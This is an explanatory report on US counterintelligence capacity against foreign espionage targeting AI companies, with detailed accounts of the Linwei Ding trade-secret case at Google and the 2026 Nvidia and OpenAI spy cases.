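# Counterintelligence capacity to protect AI research from foreign espionage

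## What counterintelligence agencies do and what they protect in AI research

Counterintelligence means finding, understanding and thwarting the activities of foreign intelligence services. Counterespionage is the narrower task of investigating particular people suspected of spying. For most of the twentieth century, both centred on government secrets, which were kept in government buildings or by defence contractors with state-vetted staff. The most advanced artificial intelligence, by contrast, comes mostly from private companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. University groups do much of the research behind it, and both the companies and the universities hire internationally. The question of capacity is whether counterintelligence agencies have enough people with enough technical knowledge to notice when a foreign state takes this work and to find out who took it.

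On 21 July 2026 former officials gave a fairly gloomy account of American counterintelligence to the House Intelligence Committee, which oversees the country's intelligence agencies, at a hearing on the 25 years since the attacks of 11 September 2001. The committee's chairman, Rick Crawford, said in his opening statement that China and Russia had taken advantage of American weaknesses in counterintelligence (House Intelligence Committee, 2026). The witnesses then turned to AI companies, according to Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026). Frank Cilluffo, a homeland security official under George W. Bush, said that China's main civilian intelligence service, the Ministry of State Security, would now be "looking at frontier model companies", the firms that build the most capable AI. H. R. McMaster, national security adviser in Donald Trump's first term,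 said counterintelligence had lagged far behind because counterterrorism drew resources away from tracking China after 2001. Ben Buchanan, who advised the Biden White House on AI, stressed how many of the targets are now private companies. Seth Jones, in *25 Years After 9/11*, his written testimony for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, described American intelligence efforts against hostile states as "far too siloed, under-resourced, and unprepared".

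These are the opinions of former government officials, not staff counts. Still, the witnesses had served three presidents from two parties, and they made similar complaints.

### What there is to steal

Most lists of what to protect in AI research put model weights first. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who copies them can run the model without paying to train it. In *China's Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology*, testimony from a think tank that promotes President Trump's agenda, Yusuf Mahmood (2026) says that stolen weights work at once for anyone with enough chips, while stolen trade secrets about how to build models take more skill and money to exploit. Mahmood quotes Anthropic's security chief, who reported spending almost half the job thinking about "that one file".

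Stolen weights become outdated, though, because developers replace their leading models within months. A thief who learns the training methods can keep making new models. These methods include model design, data preparation, the settings that keep a long training run from failing, and the knowledge of which experiments were a waste of time. Some of this exists only in engineers' heads. The rest is hard to restrict because, as Mahmood points out, many engineers, researchers and support staff need it to do their jobs.

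Chip and data centre designs are a third target. Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer whom a jury convicted in January 2026, took more than 2,000 pages on the company's AI infrastructure. Unpublished research at companies and universities is a fourth. University groups publish most of their findings, so a result often stays secret only until the paper comes out, which makes the value of the secret hard to establish afterwards.

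Andrew Lohn (2026), in *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, testimony from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, adds two items that a traditional list of what to protect would miss. The first is the record of thousands of flaws that AI companies have used their models to find in other people's software, which an attacker could exploit until they are fixed. The second is models that are not on general release, such as Anthropic's Mythos at the time of the testimony, because a foreign government that wants to know what they can do has to steal them.

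Lohn is also more cautious than most witnesses about how badly China wants American AI technology. In Lohn's account, Chinese developers compete mainly for reach, with cheap models that are good enough, and Beijing blocks American AI services and has held back purchases of American chips even when Washington allowed them. Lohn still thinks the acquisition effort is real and growing. But an investigator who assumes that a foreign state values every file equally will spend time on the wrong ones.

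### How it leaves, and who can see it

In his Hudson Institute testimony to the House committee, *A New Counterintelligence Map for the AI Age*, David Feith sorts the threats to AI companies into insiders, hacking, and distillation. Recruitment of staff should be a fourth category, because it is often legal and different people are in a position to notice it.

An insider is an employee or contractor who misuses legitimate access. When an insider copies files, the company's records show which files the account opened, how many, at what hour, and where they went. No government agency routinely sees those records, but investigators can see other parts of the person's life, such as travel, payments, a business registered abroad or contact with a known intelligence officer. Either kind of evidence can look innocent on its own. Nationality does little to help identify insiders. Mahmood cites a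 2022 estimate that about 38 per cent of top AI researchers at American institutions took their first degree in China, and warns that Chinese law obliges citizens to assist state intelligence work. Even if one accepts the warning, a trait shared by more than a third of the leading researchers cannot distinguish the few who steal.

Evidence of network intrusions is split more evenly between companies and the government. A company monitors its own network, while the National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts foreign communications and may learn from them that a company is a target before the company notices anything. Mahmood mentions one publicly known attempt, in which a Chinese hacking group sent personalised, deceptive emails to OpenAI staff. Mahmood also states that foreign states regularly steal the weights of leading models, but this claim relies on unnamed insiders in a 2025 report by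 the firm Gladstone AI and deserves little confidence until someone identifies a case.

Recruiters may offer a job, a research grant or a paid consultation, or threaten relatives at home. The employer may see only a resignation letter. Government is better placed to detect recruitment, because the same recruiter may approach people at several firms and only an outsider can connect the approaches. The best figures come from defence work. The DCSA, the Pentagon agency that oversees security at contractors holding classified information, attributes 21 per cent of foreign approaches to the exploitation of experts, for example through paid consultations, and 16 per cent to business ties such as partnerships and supply contracts.

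Distillation can copy much of a model's ability without a spy or access to its weights. A developer sends the model huge numbers of questions and trains another model on the answers. Anthropic reported in February 2026, in figures that Mahmood repeats, that Chinese developers had held more than 16 million exchanges with its models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Only the company that runs the model can see such traffic, and it may see only a fraction of it. In September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued a joint advisory on what the NSA called "industrial-scale distillation campaigns". The agencies named six Chinese companies and warned that these companies spread their requests over many providers and resellers to avoid detection at any single point, as reported in Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets,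 intel agencies warn* (2026). Seeing a whole campaign therefore requires combining the records of several competitors.

It is unclear whether distillation is a crime. Lohn told the commission in April 2026 that it might or might not fall under the federal laws on computer fraud, copyright and economic espionage. A senator's bill pending at the time was meant to settle some of these questions. Distillation is a counterintelligence problem, but until the law is clearer, counterespionage investigators may have no grounds to arrest anyone for it.

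### One lead, from tip to outcome

In 2026 a woman approached an engineer from Google's AI division at a gym in New York. She said she came from a small Californian town near the one where he grew up, and later suggested lunch near his hotel. He became suspicious and told Google's security team, and he later learned that she was most likely a spy. The New York Times published his account, which IANS's *US AI firms face growing spy threat* (2026) summarises. Leads like this often reach a company first, so its security staff need to know what is normal. A former intelligence officer can judge a strange acquaintance, but judging a strange download takes an engineer who knows whether anyone on that team has reason to copy that folder.

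If the company calls the FBI, agents can begin with an assessment under guidelines that Attorney General Michael Mukasey issued in 2008. An assessment requires a proper purpose but no evidence of wrongdoing. Agents check files and public records and talk to people. If they have an allegation or some information that a crime or a threat to national security may exist, they can open a preliminary investigation, which runs for six months before it needs an extension. They can then use more intrusive methods, but they can't yet search a house or tap a telephone. This stage requires traditional skills such as interviewing, handling informants, speaking foreign languages, and understanding how a particular foreign intelligence service recruits. Special agents (FBI employees with powers of arrest and search) and intelligence analysts learn these skills mostly by working cases.

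To search or listen in, agents must first open a full investigation, which requires specific facts, and then normally get a judge's approval. An ordinary criminal warrant requires probable cause to believe that the search will turn up evidence of a crime. An order under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 requires probable cause to believe that the target is a foreign power or its agent, and a special court grants it in secret. Justice Department lawyers know how to prepare these applications, but they depend on others to explain the technology, so if an agent misunderstands what a document contains, the judge will read the error as fact.

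Agencies have monitored foreigners abroad under Section 702 of the same act, which does not require an individual order for each target. Jones told the committee that Section 702 had lapsed on 12 June 2026, though collection under existing court approvals might continue for a time.

Technical analysis comes next. The FBI's forensic examiners can recover deleted files and reconstruct who copied what and when. Judging whether the copied material is a valuable secret or already available in published papers takes a specialist who can read machine learning code, logs and papers. Such specialists are easiest to find at the company that reported the theft. Its engineers know the material best, but they work for the alleged victim. An agency with no specialist of its own has to take the company's valuation largely on trust.

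Linking a theft to a foreign state is often the hardest part of a case. In American law, theft of trade secrets requires only that the thief meant to benefit someone other than the owner, while economic espionage requires that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government or its agent. Analysts and linguists look for evidence of a foreign link in messages, money and intercepted communications, some of which the government will not want to reveal in court. Finding proof can take a long time. Prosecutors accuse a former OpenAI engineer of hiding a recording device in a conference room, but as of early December 2026 they had not charged him with acting for any foreign government. He has pleaded not guilty, and IANS reports that prosecutors are still investigating what he meant to do with hundreds of audio files.

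A case can then go one of three ways. Prosecutors can bring charges. Agents can warn the target, which may stop the loss within a day but will also alert the foreign service that someone has noticed. Or agents can keep watching to learn who else the recruiter meets and what the service is after. Counterintelligence and counterespionage diverge over this last option, because an arrest that closes an espionage case may cut off the intelligence agents were getting from it. In the podcast episode *National Security, Counterintelligence, and Counterespionage* (Feinberg, Pieper and Patja, 2026), two former FBI supervisors treat the two as separate kinds of investigation that require different skills. Someone who is good at interrogating suspects and recognizing courtroom evidence is not automatically good at patiently running an operation against a foreign service.

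### Who does what in the United States

The FBI leads counterintelligence inside the country and does nearly all the investigating described above. Its field offices divide the work among squads of agents and support staff, each of which handles one kind of threat. The Counterintelligence and Export Control Section of the Justice Department's National Security Division supervises the prosecutions. Federal prosecutors need the division's approval before they charge anyone with economic espionage. Another office in the division submits applications to the surveillance court.

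The National Counterintelligence and Security Center describes itself as the main organisation for integrating and coordinating this work across government. It plans, sets policy and issues warnings, but does not run cases against suspects. It is part of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which by July 2026 had shrunk to little more than half its January 2025 size, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. intelligence agency quietly cut about 200 jobs since June 1* (2026).

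The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) has the closest routine contact with private firms. It inspects contractors that hold classified information, which must report suspicious contacts. IANS reported that contractors filed more than 22,000 such reports in fiscal year 2025, from which the agency identified roughly 2,900 foreign attempts to get sensitive information or technology. But the DCSA's authority is tied to classified contracts. When an AI company does classified work, the people and rooms involved come under the agency's rules, but the researchers who train its commercial models and the computers they use largely do not. For those researchers and computers, Lohn found only generic incident-reporting requirements in California and New York law.

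The remaining agency is the NSA, which intercepts foreign communications and advises on defence. Its AI Security Center and Cybersecurity Collaboration Center can exchange threat information with companies. President Trump expanded the NSA's role in June 2026 through the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). He told the Secretaries of War and Energy, the Director of National Intelligence and the NSA, working through the AI Security Center, to form partnerships with willing companies to secure the most advanced AI. The agencies can offer threat intelligence, joint tests of defences and help with vetting staff. The memorandum is also addressed to the FBI's director, but its clause on partnerships does not mention the FBI. The clause asks agencies to coordinate and does not stop FBI agents from keeping up their own contacts with companies. But the FBI, which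 would have to investigate a theft, was not told to build the partnerships through which it might learn of one. Defense One noted after the July hearing that recent presidential orders had given the FBI and the intelligence agencies the job of protecting quantum research from spies, and that AI had no equivalent counterintelligence framework.

Small companies are the most likely to go unprotected under this arrangement. Feith told the committee that the federal government has no systematic way to recognise when a start-up has become important enough for foreign services to target, and often finds out because the firm wins a defence contract or suffers a break-in. Some states have begun to build their own counterintelligence units, which the House Intelligence Committee (2026) attributed to "significant gaps in the federal counterintelligence posture" when it called a 15 July hearing on the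 subject.

### The parts of capacity

Counterintelligence capacity depends on technical skill, experience and available time as well as headcount. Headcount matters because following one suspect around the clock takes several shifts of people. But a fully staffed office can still fail with an AI case if nobody in it can read a training log, if the people who understand the Ministry of State Security retired last year, or if the squad is busy with other work. Skill, experience and time also recover at different speeds after a loss. An agency can reassign an agent in a day and hire a programmer in months, but rebuilding ten years of counterintelligence experience takes another ten years.

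Most of the exact figures are secret because a foreign service could use them to work out how many of its officers the FBI can follow at once. The DCSA is a partial exception. *Industrial Security* (2026), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, says that the DCSA relied on just over 470 people and $160 million to oversee industrial security in fiscal year 2025, and carried out more than 4,600 security reviews. No comparable public figure shows how many FBI agents work on the theft of technology, or how many of those agents understand machine learning.

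Hiring by AI companies is an indirect sign of how scarce counterintelligence specialists are. *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence* (Jason Ma, 2026) reports figures from the workforce tracker Revelio Labs. By mid-November 2026, Anthropic had hired 33 people for counterintelligence functions that year, compared with 14 in 2025 and nine in 2024, and OpenAI had hired 22, up from nine. Most of the salaries at AI firms ranged from $200,000 to $500,000. A former Secret Service agent who now runs a security firm said that demand exceeded the supply of people with relevant experience. A government agency that loses an experienced officer to an AI company loses some of its own capacity, but that officer now works where the download records are kept and knows whom to call at the FBI.

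The strongest public evidence against the pessimistic view of counterintelligence capacity is the FBI's own arrest tally. In July 2026 the bureau announced 113 arrests of foreign spies and a 53 per cent rise in counterintelligence arrests, according to Legis1 (2026), a site that follows Congress. An agency that could no longer build cases would struggle to make that many arrests. However, some of the cases may have begun years earlier under other staff, and the totals do not show how many involved technology, let alone AI. They also leave out tips that nobody had time to follow up.

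## The Linwei Ding case at Google

Linwei Ding's theft from Google is the most fully documented theft of AI secrets because it led to a contested trial that left indictments, testimony and several judicial orders on the public record. Ding, a Chinese national, joined Google as a software engineer in May 2019 and worked on software for its AI data centres. In January 2026 a jury convicted him of trade secret theft and economic espionage, and in August the judge threw out the espionage convictions. The record is detailed enough to establish who noticed the theft and when, and it helps show how much proof a court requires to find that someone stole AI technology to benefit a foreign government.

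### A year of copying

Ding was looking for work in China well before he copied any files. According to The Wire China, a news magazine on Chinese business, he began messaging a recruiter there in August 2020, and by early 2022 the recruiter had put him in touch with six companies, with little success. One of them, Meituan, thought he had too little experience in developing AI chips. In May 2022 he had a video call with Yuan Ye, the chairman of a Beijing start-up called Rongshu that needed a chief technology officer. On 21 May he uploaded 129 files from his work laptop to a personal Google account.

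According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), Ding copied material from Google's internal documents into the Notes application on his laptop, converted the notes to PDFs, and uploaded the PDFs to his own account. He did this periodically until 2 May 2023. He uploaded more than 14,000 pages, and the government alleged that 2,425 of them contained trade secrets.

Rongshu offered Ding a job at about $14,800 a month in June 2022. He spent the following winter in China meeting investors for the company and did not tell Google about the job. By the end of May 2023, he had left Rongshu, founded his own company, Zhisuan, and applied to MiraclePlus, a Chinese start-up incubator that takes a stake in the companies it trains. He named a Google vice president he had never met as a reference and supplied an email address that prosecutors said Ding controlled. When MiraclePlus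 asked to call the vice president, Ding installed a voice-changing program.

On 24 November 2023, Ding pitched Zhisuan to investors at a MiraclePlus event in Beijing. In his slides, he promised to replicate and upgrade Google's computing platform. MiraclePlus published a summary of the pitch the next day that included his name and his history at Google.

### Who noticed what

Google's security staff first noticed Ding in early December 2023, after he uploaded 66 more files, this time from China and to a second personal account. Some contained information about Google employees, so the staff suspected that he was about to leave and poach colleagues. On 8 December an investigator, Bradley Fuller, questioned Ding, who was in China, by video. Ding denied having another job and signed a statement that he had deleted any confidential files. Fuller closed the case without learning that Google's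 logs showed a year of earlier uploads.

Ding booked a one-way flight to Beijing for 7 January and resigned on 26 December. Around 29 December, someone outside Google told the company about the MiraclePlus pitch. Nobody has publicly identified that person. Google suspended Ding's network access within an hour or so, searched his history, and found the earlier uploads, which had begun a little over 19 months before. It was slower to lock his laptop, and Ding came to the campus the next morning and deleted thousands of PDFs from the laptop before the lock took effect. Copies remained in his personal account.

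Google detected the 66 files in December, but it found the trade secrets only after the outside tip. The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* (2026) is therefore only partly right to credit Google with detecting the theft.

Matt Linton, a Google employee who worked on the investigation, testified at trial that the monitoring had failed because copying and pasting stripped out the authors' names and folder locations that the upload-monitoring software looked for. The software that tracked uploads and downloads also recorded about six million events a day. Nicholas Eftimiades, a former Defense Intelligence Agency official who tracks Chinese economic espionage, called Google's work on insider threats "horrific". That seems harsh about the copying, which was hard to spot, but fair about the badge. Ding had asked his former intern to scan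 his badge while he was in China, and she did so on three days in December. Google missed this even though it had an automatic alert for when an employee's badge and computer appear in different places.

Nothing in the indictments or the trial coverage suggests that the FBI or any other agency knew about Ding before Google called. Yet MiraclePlus had described his plans in public more than a month earlier. An analyst who read Chinese and understood AI hardware could have seen that Ding was offering to rebuild Google's data centre platform, and could have asked Google whether he still worked there, without needing a warrant or an informant.

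### From referral to search

Google collected Ding's work devices from his house on 4 January 2024 and referred the case to the FBI the next day. Agents discovered that he had a flight in two days. They obtained a search warrant and were at his door at about six the following morning. A week later they used another warrant to get the contents of his personal accounts. The bureau had enough people in San Francisco to begin a search within about a day of the referral.

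The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part Motion to Suppress* (2025) describes how 18 officers and agents broke down the door with a battering ram, pointed guns at Ding and handcuffed him. Two agents then removed the handcuffs, told him he was not under arrest, and questioned him in a car. They held him there for more than three hours but never gave him a Miranda warning, the statement of rights that police must read to a suspect in custody before questioning. The government argued that Ding had been free to go. Judge Vince Chhabria disagreed and barred prosecutors from using Ding's statements, but let them use the evidence from his devices because he had given up his passwords voluntarily.

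This was a mistake in basic police procedure that technical training would not have prevented. It was probably not the reason the government lost the espionage convictions. In the exchanges that The Wire China quotes, Ding told the agents that he took the notes only for his career, which would have done little to prove that he meant to help Beijing.

### Proving that the files were secret and valuable

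The files Ding was accused of taking described the hardware and software Google used to train and run AI models: its Tensor Processing Units (AI chips it designs itself), machines it built around graphics chips bought from another company, a custom network card, and the software that makes thousands of chips work together as one supercomputer. Prosecutors did not accuse him of taking any model weights.

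The U.S. Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024) contained four counts of trade secret theft and referred to more than 500 confidential files. By February 2025, the government's estimate of the theft had grown to more than 1,000 files, and prosecutors had sorted the secrets into seven categories. They charged each category as both trade secret theft and economic espionage, for a total of 14 counts.

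Information is a trade secret only if it is secret, its owner has taken reasonable measures to protect it, and it is valuable because others do not have it. Ding's lawyers disputed all three points. Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* (2026) reported that, at the opening of the trial, they said much of the technology was already public in Google's patents and one document marked confidential was an image of a cartoon. They compared each document to a single piece of a complex puzzle, worth little without the billions that Google had spent on the rest. In their closing argument, they said more than 160,000 people at Google could open many of the 105 documents at issue, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026). Their technical expert, Steve Novak, found it "very implausible"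 that anyone could rebuild Google's system from those documents.

Prosecutors relied on several kinds of witness, according to the daily summaries in Law360's *USA v. Ding*. Google's security staff explained how the company protected its files and how Ding had got around those protections. An FBI agent testified about the fake email account and the voice-changing software. To establish the files' value, prosecutors called a computer science professor from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and a foreign policy expert who could speak to China's interest in AI. The government's experts testified that the documents would let Ding "skip huge parts of the design process" for a system that Google had spent more than ten years developing.

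Google's chip designers barely feature in the published accounts of the trial, although press summaries don't list every witness. The company's technical knowledge mattered most at the beginning, when its investigators saw file names that matched internal code names for its most advanced chips. An FBI agent would not have recognised those names. By the time of the trial, the government had an independent academic to support Google's valuation, but an expert hired for a trial comes too late to help an agent decide in the first week whether a lead is worth pursuing.

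Prosecutors also had to defend security measures that had missed Ding for 19 months. The law requires only reasonable protection, and the jury took less than three hours to convict him on every count. Ding then asked for an acquittal or a new trial, arguing among other things that the government should have identified which parts of each document were secret. Chhabria denied both requests on 29 June 2026. According to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026), he found "overwhelming evidence" that Ding took the secrets to benefit himself and Zhisuan. The technical side of the case held up, unlike in several earlier prosecutions of university scientists.

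### Why the espionage convictions fell

To win on the espionage counts, prosecutors had to prove the theft and also show that Ding intended or knew that it would benefit the Chinese government, an organisation it controls, or its agent.

That is in some ways easier to prove than the word "espionage" suggests. Ding had asked for the charges to be dismissed because no government had sponsored the theft and he had disclosed nothing. Chhabria ruled that the law requires neither sponsorship nor disclosure, according to Courthouse News' *Ex-Google employee must face charges of stealing AI secrets* (2025). The benefit can be financial, strategic or reputational, but it has to go to the Chinese state. Helping China as a country or making money for oneself isn't enough. Chhabria already thought it "dubious" that Ding had meant to help the government rather than take an opportunity it was offering.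 That spring, Law360 reported, Chhabria had told lawyers he "can't shake the feeling" that prosecutors would not have brought the case over a different country.

The government had plenty of evidence that Ding dealt with the Chinese state. In November 2023 he met Lingang Group, a state-owned company in Shanghai, and told the head of MiraclePlus that Lingang would invest 10 million yuan in Zhisuan if MiraclePlus took part. He then met officials from a government-backed technology zone in Chongqing. His pitch listed a state-owned supercomputer maker and a ministry think tank as prospective customers. In December he applied to a government talent programme in Shanghai, writing that his product would help China reach international standards in computing infrastructure. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, the trial evidence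 showed that he intended to help two state-controlled entities by working on an AI supercomputer and custom chips.

All of this happened in the autumn and early winter of 2023, after the thefts in the indictment, which took place between June 2022 and 17 April 2023. The legal question is what Ding intended when he took the files. At a hearing in May 2026, prosecutors argued that a jury could reasonably infer that intent from his later conduct. Chhabria called that "too great a leap", according to Courthouse News' *Former Google engineer convicted of stealing AI trade secrets for Chinese companies*.

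Prosecutors also argued that Ding committed a theft in December 2023, by which time he was certainly courting state bodies. That month, after signing the statement that he had deleted everything, he downloaded the stolen files from his cloud account to his own computer. Chhabria did not see how moving files that Ding had already stolen could be another theft. At a second hearing in June, described in Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*, he added that prosecutors had never presented the download to the jury as a separate theft. Ding's lawyer, Grant Fondo, said that they could have fixed the problem "with a few sentences".

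On 20 August Chhabria acquitted Ding of all seven espionage counts. To do so, he had to find that no rational jury could have convicted on the evidence. He described the trial as a rare one in which the government had won a conviction without enough proof of one element of the crime. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) quotes his reasons. He found that nothing at trial indicated that any of Ding's colleagues in China worked for the government, or that Ding meant to give trade secrets to anyone who did. By late 2023, he wrote, Ding had only developed "an intent to make money off the Chinese government".

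That last point is debatable. A government that buys a supercomputer built on Google's designs presumably benefits from it, and in 2025 Chhabria himself thought a plan to serve government bodies was enough to send the charge to trial. His argument about timing is harder to answer, because prosecutors had no evidence from the months of copying that Ding was thinking about the Chinese state at all.

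### The sentence, the appeals and the sanctions

The espionage counts had carried up to 15 years each, according to Reuters, and each theft count still carried up to ten. On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. He also ordered Ding to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine, Miller (2026) reported in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*. The FBI's counterintelligence chief had celebrated the jury's verdict as the first conviction for AI-related economic espionage, but the acquittal left only the conviction for trade secret theft.

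Ding is appealing against his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. Prosecutors can appeal when a judge acquits a defendant after a guilty verdict, but no published report confirms that they have done so in this case.

On 19 October the State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan and four entities connected with MiraclePlus: its management company, two of its funds and a subsidiary. Americans may no longer invest in them or buy significant amounts of their shares or bonds, according to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). The department acted under the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, which covers foreigners who take part in or benefit from significant thefts of American trade secrets. The Act does not require proof that a foreign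 government benefited, the point on which the espionage charges had failed, so the sanctions are not new evidence of a state link. The choice of targets is a little odd, since prosecutors had told the jury that Ding deceived MiraclePlus to get in.

### Was there a state link to find?

One explanation for the acquittal is that investigators missed proof that better counterintelligence work would have found. The FBI arrived eight months after Ding had finished the uploads that prosecutors charged as theft. No agent had watched him meet anyone in 2022, and most of the people who knew what he was planning then were in China, beyond the reach of an American subpoena. The government may also hold intercepted messages that it chose not to reveal in court, although officials had promoted the case so heavily that they had a strong reason to use any evidence they could.

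However, investigators had an unusually full view of Ding's private life, including his devices, his accounts and his messages with his own employees, the recruiter and Yuan. In August 2022 Yuan asked him to brief Rongshu's software team on Google's internal document library. Ding postponed the briefing until his return to China, explaining that the documents were confidential but that what he knew would not be once he had left Google. The exchange reads like a start-up seeking a rival's secrets, and neither man mentioned the government. The closest hint of a government link came in late 2023, when an employee compared the team's hardships to those of Qian Xuesen, who left the United States in the 1950s and later helped build China's missile programme. Ding told her to drop the subject. That may have been caution or embarrassment, and in any case it came months after the copying.

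Ding also did not behave much like someone directed by an intelligence service. A service with a source inside Google's AI infrastructure group would want him to stay there and keep quiet. Ding instead approached Chinese employers and venture capital funds that turned him down, and then advertised his access to Google's technology from a stage in Beijing. Chhabria called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" in his ruling, according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. Two defence lawyers, Adams and Brown (2026), observe in *United States v. Ding tests the limits of economic espionage* that a defendant's ineptitude can undermine proof that he meant to help a foreign state.

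Ding most likely had no link to the Chinese state while he was copying the files, and began to form a commercial one afterwards. That later link would still matter to counterintelligence officers, because China's talent programmes and state-backed investors reward people who bring technology home, so the state can gain from a theft that no official ordered. No one has shown that this happened in Ding's case. Prosecutors offered no evidence that he sent the files to anybody or opened them after the upload.

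More staff at the Justice Department would probably not have saved the espionage counts. The department has lost counterintelligence prosecutors since 2025, but Casey Boome, who signed the first indictment in March 2024, was still arguing the case in June 2026. Earlier detection would have helped more. If Fuller had searched a year of logs on 8 December 2023, Google could have called the FBI while Ding was still in China looking for state customers. Agents would have had about four weeks before his flight to find out whether any of those customers was asking for Google's designs.

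## The Nvidia and OpenAI cases of autumn 2026

Google found out about Linwei Ding before any government agency did. Two more cases came to light in autumn 2026, and in one of them the government knew first. American intelligence agencies apparently knew for months about a threat to the chief executive of Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, and did not tell him. OpenAI staff found a hidden recorder themselves, and prosecutors raised a possible foreign connection only later. Neither case has gone to trial, and most of the Nvidia story comes from unnamed officials.

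### The Nvidia case

On 8 November 2026, Nvidia's co-founder and chief executive, Jensen Huang, told staff in NVIDIA's *A Message to Our Company* that he had been unfaithful to his wife, without naming the woman. News reports identified her as Alice Huang, who is not related to him and once ran Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that bought large numbers of Nvidia's advanced chips. Tatlow's *What Kind of ‘Asset’ Was Alice Huang—and What Did China Want?* reports that American intelligence officials have concluded she was an asset of China's Ministry of State Security. An asset is someone who helps an intelligence service, usually without being on its staff. Prosecutors have not charged Alice Huang, and her whereabouts are unknown. Beijing calls the allegations smears.

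Nobody has published the American intelligence on Alice Huang. The fullest account of it is The Straits Times' *US tracked Alice Huang’s contacts with China spy agency during Nvidia affair* (2026), a republished New York Times report. Its sources, who knew of the intelligence reports, said Huang was in touch with a ministry officer from spring 2025 until autumn 2026, which covers at least part of the affair. They also said her business partner, Kang Wei, had worked with the same ministry. ABC News' *Woman at center of Nvidia scandal* (2026) also reports her contact with the ministry, citing officials, though the two newsrooms may have had the same sources.

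Contact with a spy agency is also weaker evidence of spying than acting on its orders. No public evidence shows that the ministry told Alice Huang to begin the relationship, or that she passed on anything she learned from it. President Trump and other allies of Jensen Huang have questioned whether she was a spy.

If this was a recruitment or an attempt at one, it had excellent cover, because a large customer needs no excuse to meet a supplier's chief executive. The Google engineer whom a stranger approached at a New York gym, by contrast, had reason to wonder why she was so interested in him. Jensen Huang at first described his dealings with the customer as ordinary business, and Taiwanese television broadcast footage of the two talking in a Taipei restaurant in May 2025. Software that looks for unusual downloads would not have flagged such meetings.

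Former FBI counterintelligence agent Buma (2026) argues in *The Chinese Honey Trap at NVIDIA* that people can be more valuable targets than documents or networks because of their knowledge, authority and influence. At Nvidia, authority may have mattered most, because the chief executive has a say in who gets scarce chips and had lobbied Washington not to restrict exports to China. American officials are investigating whether Alice Huang and Kang were part of a network of companies that smuggled Nvidia chips to China. Nobody has shown that the affair influenced a sale or a policy, but an investigator looking only for stolen chip designs could miss that kind of harm.

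### Who knew, and when

The public does not know when the agencies decided that Alice Huang was an asset. The agencies now know of contacts in spring 2025 but may not have discovered them until later. Figliuzzi (2026), a former head of FBI counterintelligence, writes in *The Nvidia Honeypot* that Trump heard about the threat roughly a year before November 2026, which would mean that someone was worried by late 2025.

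The firmest date is late March 2026, when Marco Rubio, who is both secretary of state and national security adviser, set out the finding in a memo, according to *A Counterintelligence Expert Wonders* (2026), an essay by the intelligence scholar Jan Goldman republished by Factkeepers. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, also received a warning, Curi and Caputo (2026) reported in *Scoop*. His department, which controls chip exports, cleared sales of advanced AI chips in May. That month Rubio told Trump about the affair on the flight to a summit in China, according to reports relayed by Stauffer (2026) in *Rubio Briefed Lutnick on Nvidia CEO's Alleged Affair With Chinese Spy*.

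The New York Times reported that advisers raised the matter with Trump at least twice before it became public. Both times he played down the concerns and made clear he did not want to get involved. Officials said he saw Jensen Huang as a valuable ally and Nvidia as essential to the economy and the stock market.

In October the New York Times reported that the United States had identified Alice Huang as a Chinese intelligence asset, and that surveillance aimed at her had picked up Nvidia's CEO, Jensen Huang. No one in the administration warned him. By 7 November reporters had learned that China's main intelligence agency had reportedly recruited her (Moon 2026, *China's main intelligence agency reportedly recruited the spy who targeted NVIDIA's CEO*).

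The next day NVIDIA's board opened an investigation "in light of recent reporting", which suggests that the directors had also learned of the problem from the press. The board said it had no reason to believe that the company's secrets or national security had been compromised, but it said this on the day the investigation began, before there were any findings. The independent directors then hired Joon Kim, a former acting US attorney in New York, and his law firm to investigate, according to NVIDIA.

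Jensen Huang resigned within days, after the New York Times reported that he had also had an affair with a subordinate. Trump wanted him back, and the board at first refused, but by 3 December Huang was testifying to the Senate Banking Committee as chief executive again, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Why FBI, CIA Missed Jensen Huang's Suspected Spy Links* (2026).

It is unclear how much the FBI has done. *Here's What Trump Said About The FBI Probing NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (Lilly, 2026) reported on 10 November that Trump had confirmed the bureau was investigating. But according to the commentator Curlee (2026), Huang told the senators that the FBI had never questioned him, and Nvidia still has his devices. If so, agents have skipped the most obvious steps to work out what he might have given away. Trump has since written that the Justice Department has no evidence that Huang broke the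 law. That may well be true, but a person can be tricked into revealing a great deal without committing a crime.

### Defensive briefings

Jensen Huang never received a defensive briefing, a private meeting in which counterintelligence agents tell a target that someone close to them has links to a foreign intelligence service and advise them on what to do. The agents may also ask what the target has already shared. They do not need proof of a crime, so a briefing suits cases where the suspect is abroad or the evidence is too secret for court.

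In 2015 the FBI told Eric Swalwell, a Democratic congressman from California, that Christine Fang, a Chinese national he had met three years earlier, was a suspected spy. She left for China during the investigation, according to The Washington Times (2024). The warning made Swalwell safer, but Fang's departure put her out of the FBI's reach.

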